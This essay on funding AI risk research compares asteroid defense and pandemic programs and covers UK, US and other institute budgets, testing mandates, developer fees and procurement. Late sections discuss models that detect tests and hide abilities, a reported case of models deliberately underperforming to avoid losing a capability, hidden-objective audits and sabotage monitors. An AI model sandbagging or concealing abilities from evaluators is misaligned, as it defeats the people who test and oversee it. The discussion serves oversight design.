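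ARIA takes a third approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program begun in 2024 to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. In the original design, researchers would build a detailed model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid. One AI would propose actions and supply a proof that they were safe according to that model, and a simpler program would check the proof before allowing them. Skeptics doubt that anyone can describe the real world accurately enough for such a proof to provide much assurance, though the method could work in narrower settings.

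ARIA, which pays outside teams, is more secure than AISI. Parliament created the agency in 2022 and barred ministers from dissolving it for ten years. That protection doesn't extend to its AI program, which ARIA can change or end whenever it finds a better use for the money.

### The American center

The Commerce Department announced an American AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, during the week of the Bletchley summit and two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it for fiscal 2024.

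President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. His administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and gave more attention to national security and competition with China.

Congress again provided up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, in a spending law that passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. Congress also told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. These sums appear in the statement that accompanies the law, which Congress directed agencies to follow, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST can't spend less than the $55 million, but the $10 million is only a maximum, so it could spend less on CAISI and still comply.

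The administration asked to increase CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update*, which Gates and Szakal (2026) presented to NIST's advisers in June. The center would test commercial models for dangers involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. It would also analyze Chinese models and promote the use of American AI abroad. The increase would therefore pay for both AI risk research and industrial policy, but the request does not include a breakdown between them.

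The request also put the center in competition with its own agency. NIST's laboratories would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million even with $17 million more for AI, so their other work would lose about $132 million:

($843.9 million − $729.2 million) + $17.0 million = $131.7 million

The House proposed slightly less for the laboratories than the President had, $725.4 million.

### How much should Congress authorize?

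On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the administration wanted for 2027 alone.

Obernolte called that "insufficient" for the work the bill assigned to the center. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet tell exactly how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more than $20 million but did not want the number to endanger the bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could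 hire.

| Proposal or law | CAISI ($ millions a year) |
|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | Up to 10 |
| House committee bill, 2027–2032 | 20 |
| President's request for 2027 | 28 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 100 |

Britain was spending £60 million on AISI, about $80 million at October's exchange rate and roughly seven times what the United States was spending on CAISI. Even under the President's request, CAISI would have about a third of AISI's regular budget.

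Congress could still appropriate more than $20 million, but members who wanted to spend less could cite the authorized amount. The authorization would mainly help by making the center harder for a future commerce secretary to close. Obernolte was also working on a broader draft with Lori Trahan, the Democrat who later introduced the pandemic preparedness bill. The draft combined the center's legal basis with safety rules for advanced models and a provision overriding many state AI laws. That provision could delay the center's authorization even though nobody on the committee opposed the center, much as added measures had delayed the renewal of the pandemic act.

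CAISI's budget remained unsettled after the November elections. Later that month, the Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill for commerce, justice and science agencies, which would provide $81.1 billion, about 4 percent more than in 2026 (*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). CAISI's requested $28 million would be about 0.03 percent of that. By early December, the House and Senate had not agreed on final amounts.

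### Canada, Europe and Asia

After the Bletchley summit, other governments set up their own institutes. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link them in a network. In its 2024 budget, Canada had promised C$50 million over five years for an institute, which it opened that November. Some of the money pays government scientists, and some goes to university researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization.

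The European Union has the strongest legal basis. Its AI Act, which took effect in 2024, gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to examine the most capable models. But the office is mainly a regulator and has a modest research budget. In 2025 it offered outside experts contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess dangers such as loss of control and biological weapons.

Japan placed its AI safety institute in a government technology agency in February 2024. Singapore made an existing university center its institute. The center had received S$50 million in 2022 for work on trustworthy technology in general. South Korea opened its institute in a state research laboratory in November 2024, and its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis.

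The table shows what supports each of the main programs.

| Program | Legal basis | Money | Duration | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF safety program | Agency decision | Up to $20 million, partly private | Two rounds from 2023 | University researchers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision, with a budget line | £60 million a year, plus £120 million | To 2029/30, with a review in 2027 | Mainly its own staff |
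| Alignment Project | AISI decision, with partners | £27 million, partly private | Depends on contributions | Outside researchers |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Agency has a statute, program does not | £59 million | Several years from 2024 | Outside teams |
| US CAISI | Commerce Department decision | Up to $10 million | One year at a time | Mainly its own staff |
| Canadian institute | Government decision | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Government and university researchers |
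| EU AI Office | Statute | About €9 million in safety contracts | Set by EU budgets | Its own staff and contractors |

### Adding it up

No government or donor keeps an official total of spending on AI risk research. The regular budgets of the British, American and Canadian institutes total about $100 million a year, more than four-fifths of it British. Donors give at least tens of millions more. AI companies probably spend more than either, though the amount is uncertain.

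Adding these figures together would count some money twice. A grant from Open Philanthropy to NSF appears in both organizations' records, and OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project could appear as company spending, a donation and part of a government program. The totals also mix yearly budgets with sums that cover five years or have no stated period. AISI's extra £120 million could raise the three institutes' combined annual budget by about half if it is spread over three years, or by less than a third if it is spread over six.

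## Which lessons carry over to AI risk research

The economist Charles Jones calculated in 2025 that society should spend a substantial fraction of its income on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, replied by working out what the United States had actually paid to reduce the risk from asteroids. Judith Chevalier put the yearly chance of an asteroid destroying the country, or a large part of it, at 2.4 in a million and guessed that NASA's work had halved it. Over ten years, at a generous cost estimate of $3 billion, this gives:

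1.2 in a million × 10 years × 340 million people ≈ 4,080 lives saved in expectation

$3 billion ÷ 4,080 ≈ $735,000 per life

Jones had valued a life at $7.5 million, about ten times Chevalier's figure. Chevalier's figure is somewhat too low because it counts an asteroid that would destroy one American city as killing everyone in the country. Leaving out those smaller asteroids raises it to about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's. If the comparison is fair, AI researchers should not expect a good economic argument to raise as much money as it justifies, even when the public agrees with it.

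Chevalier also explained where the comparison fails. Engineers know fairly well how to deflect an asteroid, but nobody has a comparable method for AI. The probability of an AI disaster is also a matter of judgment, so voters can't easily tell whether their government is spending enough.

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, preferred the comparison with pandemics. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, he suggested that AI policy borrow from the White House pandemic office, which had legal duties to coordinate agencies, run drills and advise the President. He conceded that scientists understand viruses much better than AI systems and that AI threats are more varied. The pandemic office had lost almost all its staff by the middle of 2025, despite its legal duties.

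### A mandate, a budget line and a duty to publish

NASA's 2005 survey mandate came with no money, and the agency waited five years to request a substantial increase. But Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022) reported that planned funding for planetary defense was $55 million above NASA's request because Congress wanted faster progress toward the mandate's 90 percent goal. Legislators who want to spend more than an agency requested can cite a legal target as their reason.

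The American center for testing AI models still has no law authorizing it, and its $10 million appropriation did not keep it working normally. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, a new director lasted only days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

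The budget would not have shown any of this, because the amount of money did not change. The law authorizing the AI center should therefore also require it to publish a list of the models it has tested and what it found, except for details that would help an attacker. Britain's institute has no statute either, but it has several times as much money as the American center and a budget published years ahead. The British case suggests that if advocates had to choose, they should secure the money first. A statute would still be worth having because it would make the American center harder to close.

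### Whose needs the research would serve

The asteroid search grew when NASA needed destinations for astronauts. AI risk research could likewise go to an agency that has its own use for it. NIST's work is measurement, so testing models suits it. It has started a voluntary program that scores AI models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But NIST warned against assuming that the early scores predict performance in real use, and a score for doing a task well does not measure danger.

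Defense and intelligence agencies have more money and an obvious interest in cyberattacks and weapons. The usual objection is that they would take the parts of the research they need and drop the rest. Some evidence supports this. Wasil noticed that President Biden's 2023 order on AI gave agencies clear duties on infrastructure and weapons, but didn't make clear who should study AI systems that escape human control. Britain's institute took on more crime and national security work when it changed its name.

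NASA's search largely avoided this problem because a telescope used to find places to send astronauts also finds dangerous asteroids. Different kinds of AI research overlap less. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon reveals little about whether the model would deceive its operators. The lesson therefore carries over best to work that both kinds of research need, such as secure testing facilities and ways of monitoring AI agents. Alignment research probably needs separate funding, awarded as grants to people outside the agency who are free to publish.

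The same disagreement has already begun over the American center. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials had asked the center to report informally to a White House office. Being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money, as some people think, but could also lead it to soften its findings to please the industry, as critics fear.

### Plans that are ready before a crisis

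When bird flu and swine flu brought emergency money, health officials already had plans for using some of it. The political scientist John Kingdon called such moments policy windows, which open briefly and unpredictably. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, applies Kingdon's work to AI and argues that groups with finished proposals and the right contacts have an outsized influence on what legislators do when a window opens.

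Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, make a similar case for international agreements. Their paper for the British policy institute Chatham House compares the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. They argue that a crisis speeds up the use of existing institutions and legal powers but seldom creates new ones. Central banks could act quickly in 2008 because they already had the powers, the staff and a shared understanding of the problem. During COVID-19, governments argued about the origin of the virus and whom to blame, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. The paper recommends strengthening AI safety institutes and drafting agreements before a crisis. It cites an American proposal to reduce the use of certain refrigerant gases, which was ready years before countries adopted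 it in 2016.

The autumn of 2026 provides a rough test of the Chatham House argument. After reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Britain promised its institute another £120 million. In the United States, President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without saying how the government would check it. His administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Britain had a working institute to fund, while the American center had no permanent leader. This fits the argument, though the two governments already had different views on regulating AI.

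Others doubt that a crisis would help much, as the title of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* suggests. One participant in the discussion of that essay cited the 2021 pandemic plan, whose supporters had enough influence in the Biden administration to get the money proposed but not enough to protect it from competing interests. The plan failed even though it had detailed costs and came during the worst pandemic in a century. A ready proposal is useful only if somebody with power will defend it against cuts.

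A more basic difficulty is that AI researchers have not agreed on what a good program would cost. Representative Jay Obernolte withdrew his amendment for $100 million a year partly because nobody could justify an exact figure. In 2010, the National Research Council handled a similar problem with asteroids by describing what three levels of spending would achieve. An equivalent analysis for AI could start from the number of models that need testing.

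### What donors can pay for

Private donors helped Spacewatch survive and paid for biodefense specialists, but they could not build the Sentinel telescope. The simplest conclusion is that philanthropy should support people, methods and plans, and leave the largest costs to governments.

Much current AI philanthropy follows that pattern. Open Philanthropy, for example, asked researchers for better ways to evaluate AI, noting that test results are hard to interpret and that outside evaluators have trouble getting access to models. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* justifies its grants by calling basic safety research a global public good that companies have too little reason to fund.

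But the lack of money that stopped Sentinel is less of an obstacle for AI risk research. The telescope would have cost $450 million, and its backers raised less than $2 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience would pay for 55 such telescopes. AI donors could afford large capital projects. The nearest equivalent of a telescope is probably a computing center where outside researchers can study advanced models.

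There are still two reasons to want public money for that. The computers would need replacing every few years, so somebody would have to keep paying, and much of the private wealth comes from AI companies, which have an interest in what the research finds. The AI Safety Fund, which is smaller, illustrates the first problem. Companies and philanthropists put more than $10 million into it in 2023, and after two rounds of grants, what remains will go to narrowly defined projects, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

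### Rewriting the 2005 asteroid goal for AI

The 2005 act specified a type of object, a size threshold, the share to find and a deadline. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, contains definitions that would work for much of an AI version of that mandate. The right-hand column below shows an invented mandate that uses those definitions, as the law firm DWT explains them in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

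| Part of the goal | Asteroids, 2005 | AI models, invented |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Asteroids and comets that come near Earth's orbit | New models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Threshold | At least 140 meters wide | Able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
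| Share | 90 percent found | 90 percent tested |
| Deadline | End of 2020 | Before release, from 2029 |

The test would look for three abilities named in the New York law: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of the developer or user.

New York requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and large developers must also publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, but it does not require the government to test anything. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, comes closer to the invented mandate because it would require independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*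 (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

Some of the translation works well. Astronomers have to estimate how many asteroids exist, whereas a government can simply require developers to register. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, though it is unclear whether that will last. With a list of models, an agency can also calculate a budget. Suppose that one test takes 12 specialists two months, at $400,000 a year each, and $1.2 million worth of computing:

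12 × (2 ÷ 12) × $400,000 + $1.2 million = $2 million per model

If developers release 20 covered models a year, testing all of them would cost $40 million. The $20 million a year in the House committee's bill for the American center would pay for half of the tests. All these inputs are made up, but an agency could replace them with real ones, and Congress could then see which models would go untested at each level of spending.

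The 90 percent share is the first thing to change for AI. Surveys tend to miss small, dark asteroids, but a 90 percent testing requirement could miss the most dangerous models, because their developers have the most reason to avoid a test. With 20 models a year, the law could instead require testing all of them and make the agency name any it missed.

A harder problem is that the set of AI models to test keeps growing. The asteroids that astronomers found in 2005 are still in the catalog, so a survey whose budget stalls keeps the share it has reached. But if an agency can afford 20 tests a year, and developers release 20 models one year and 40 the next, the share it tests drops from 100 percent to 50. Developers also keep changing models after release, and anyone can modify one whose weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are free to download. The law would have to specify how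 large a change requires a new test.

The definition of a covered model would also go out of date. Suppose better training methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained at the legal threshold using one-ninth of the computing, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and would not have to submit the new model. Testing before release also doesn't help with a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally. New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send regulators summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

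No instrument can measure how dangerous an AI model is. A 140-meter asteroid of a given density and speed will carry the same energy next decade, but a model becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to better tools and less dangerous when hospitals and power companies improve their defenses. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) concludes that such poorly understood and fast-changing risks call for rules that regulators can adapt. Adaptable rules are sensible, but they give up some of what made the asteroid goal useful to advocates, because officials who can revise a target can also quietly lower it.

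Most seriously, testing a model is not the same as finding an asteroid. Once astronomers know an orbit well enough, they can rule out an impact. A model that passes a test may lack the dangerous ability, or the test may have failed to bring it out. Suppose that 20 of 100 new models have the ability, and that the test detects it in 70 percent of those and never gives a false alarm. It catches 14 dangerous models and passes the other 6 along with 80 harmless ones:

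6 ÷ 86 ≈ 7 percent of the models that passed are dangerous

Now suppose that the models can tell when they are being tested and hide what they can do, so that the test catches only 20 percent of the dangerous ones:

16 ÷ 96 ≈ 17 percent

In this scenario, the agency has tested every model and met its legal goal, yet a model that passed is almost as likely to be dangerous as one it never tested. There is some experimental evidence for this worry. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research found that some models deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that high scores would lead their developers to remove their ability to do arithmetic.

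A better mandate would also require measuring how well the tests detect dangerous abilities. One team could train some models to have hidden dangerous abilities, and another team, not told which models those were, could try to find the abilities. The share found would be a completeness figure, like the one Alan Harris got by simulating 1,000 asteroid orbits. In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams discovered the objective. Planted abilities may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so the figure would probably be too high.

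Even this version would never be finished. It is more like running a health department than building a telescope, and in both planetary defense and pandemic preparedness, funding for ongoing work was harder to protect.

### Promising to buy safety tools

Congress gave Project BioShield ten years of money in advance and later took back more than a quarter of it. Multiyear funds are useful for AI research mainly because they let universities hire people for longer than one budget cycle. They do not have to commit an agency to one research plan for the whole period.

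A promise to buy is more specific. Suppose that the government offers $200 million for software that watches AI agents and detects sabotage. The winning product must catch 95 percent of attempts and raise a false alarm for no more than 1 in 1,000 harmless actions. A company that expects to spend $80 million developing it needs at least a 40 percent chance of success to break even:

$80 million ÷ $200 million = 40 percent

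BioShield's original rules left companies with that kind of risk. The 2006 reform allowed payment of up to half the contract as a company met milestones. If $40 million arrives that way whether or not the final product works, the company breaks even with a 25 percent chance:

($80 million − $40 million) ÷ ($200 million − $40 million) = 25 percent

The arithmetic carries over easily from vaccines, but the specification is harder to write, and the one above is bad. If agents take a million actions a day and 10 are sabotage, software that met it would catch 9 or 10 of them but also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be real, and the staff would soon stop reading them. VaxGen's contract went wrong partly because the requirements for its anthrax vaccine became stricter after it had signed. AI has no equivalent of the FDA to decide what counts as proof that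 a safety tool works, so the requirements for one could also change after a contract is signed.

A stockpiled vaccine also keeps working against the same bacterium until it expires, while a monitor that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. The government could deal with this by paying in yearly installments for as long as the product keeps passing tests on new models, with examples the company has never seen. That would push some of the risk back onto the company, so the total price would have to be higher.

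A guaranteed buyer is also less necessary when other customers exist. Governments are almost the only customers for an anthrax vaccine, but businesses want AI agents that don't damage their systems. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, expects big corporate customers and insurers to demand independent audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The UK government has invited venture capital into its Alignment Project to help researchers sell their results.

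Insurance works less well for the worst cases, since policies have limits and a catastrophe might cost more than any insurer could pay. A government promise to buy a tool would make most sense if the tool is aimed at such cases, has few ordinary customers, and can be clearly tested to see whether it works. Research into aligning a much more capable system has no product to buy yet, so it needs grants.

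### Making developers pay

Asteroids are natural, but companies create the AI systems that researchers want to make safe, which is a good reason to charge those companies for the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers should pay for checks on their models through a compulsory fee, with larger developers paying more, but should not choose who does the checking. The proposal draws on the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 for the FDA's review of new drugs, and on the American board that oversees company auditors.

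New York's RAISE Act already adopts part of the idea by requiring large developers to share the operating costs of the new office that oversees them. If five developers split the $40 million testing budget equally, each would pay $8 million, or 1.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. A sliding scale would reduce the smallest company's share, and the cost would hardly matter to the leading developers.

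Some proposals rely on companies agreeing to contribute. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money in a common fund, partly because philanthropy is unpredictable. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes opt-in fees and a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Assigning auditors prevents developers from choosing lenient ones. But the developer most in need of an audit can decline to join, so a voluntary fee would work best if customers or insurers insisted that developers pay it.

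Fees have other weaknesses. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that the FDA's fees generally go toward specific goals, such as making approvals more efficient. A similar AI fee would probably pay for testing models close to release and leave little for research on problems several years away. An agency funded by fees may also become too lenient with the companies that pay them.

Governments can also spend fee revenue on other programs. The New York Department of Financial Services, which will run the AI office, gets all its money from the firms it regulates, but the state has spent some of that revenue on firefighter training and newborn health screening.

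A tax could raise more money. Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, suggests tax credits for safety research and penalties for unsafe conduct, with the revenue redistributed. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* opposes broader taxes on AI and calls a direct tax on computing a major departure for the American tax system. That objection is weaker against a fee that only covers the cost of testing.

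### Months, decades and rival governments

Governments have sometimes acted quickly on these risks. The federal budget for biodefense research grew 28-fold in two years, and Britain set up its AI taskforce six weeks after the release of GPT-4. Planetary defense, however, did not get a separate budget until 46 years after the first asteroid search at Palomar. AI companies release new models every few months, so critics can fairly question how useful such a slow precedent is. The slowest step in funding an American program is likely to be the yearly budget, especially when a continuing resolution prevents new programs from starting.

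An agency can save time by getting money for a capability and deciding later how to use it. In April 2025, the British research agency ARIA (2025) planned to give one organization an £18 million grant for a large part of its Safeguarded AI program. By November it was concentrating on tools that could be useful sooner, such as ways to verify a firewall. ARIA (2025) explained that AI might change society earlier than expected and that information technology gives faster feedback. ARIA did not need a new law to change course. But a less committed agency could use the same freedom to abandon the research, which is why NASA's critics wanted a named budget line.

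Rivalry between governments is harder to answer. No country gains an advantage by leaving an asteroid undiscovered. Chevalier expects some countries to let others pay for AI alignment research, as most already do with asteroids. Worse, she warns, if the United States slowed its own AI development to reduce the danger, a rival could speed up and cancel the benefit.

This is a stronger argument against one country restricting AI alone than against that country funding research. Published research can make a rival's systems safer too, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Policy Is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* recommends spending on alignment while regulation remains politically difficult, partly for this reason. But governments may want to keep some results secret, since a test that shows how a model could help build a weapon may also show someone how to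 build it. Research that makes AI easier to control can also make it more useful, which gives competitors another reason to hurry.
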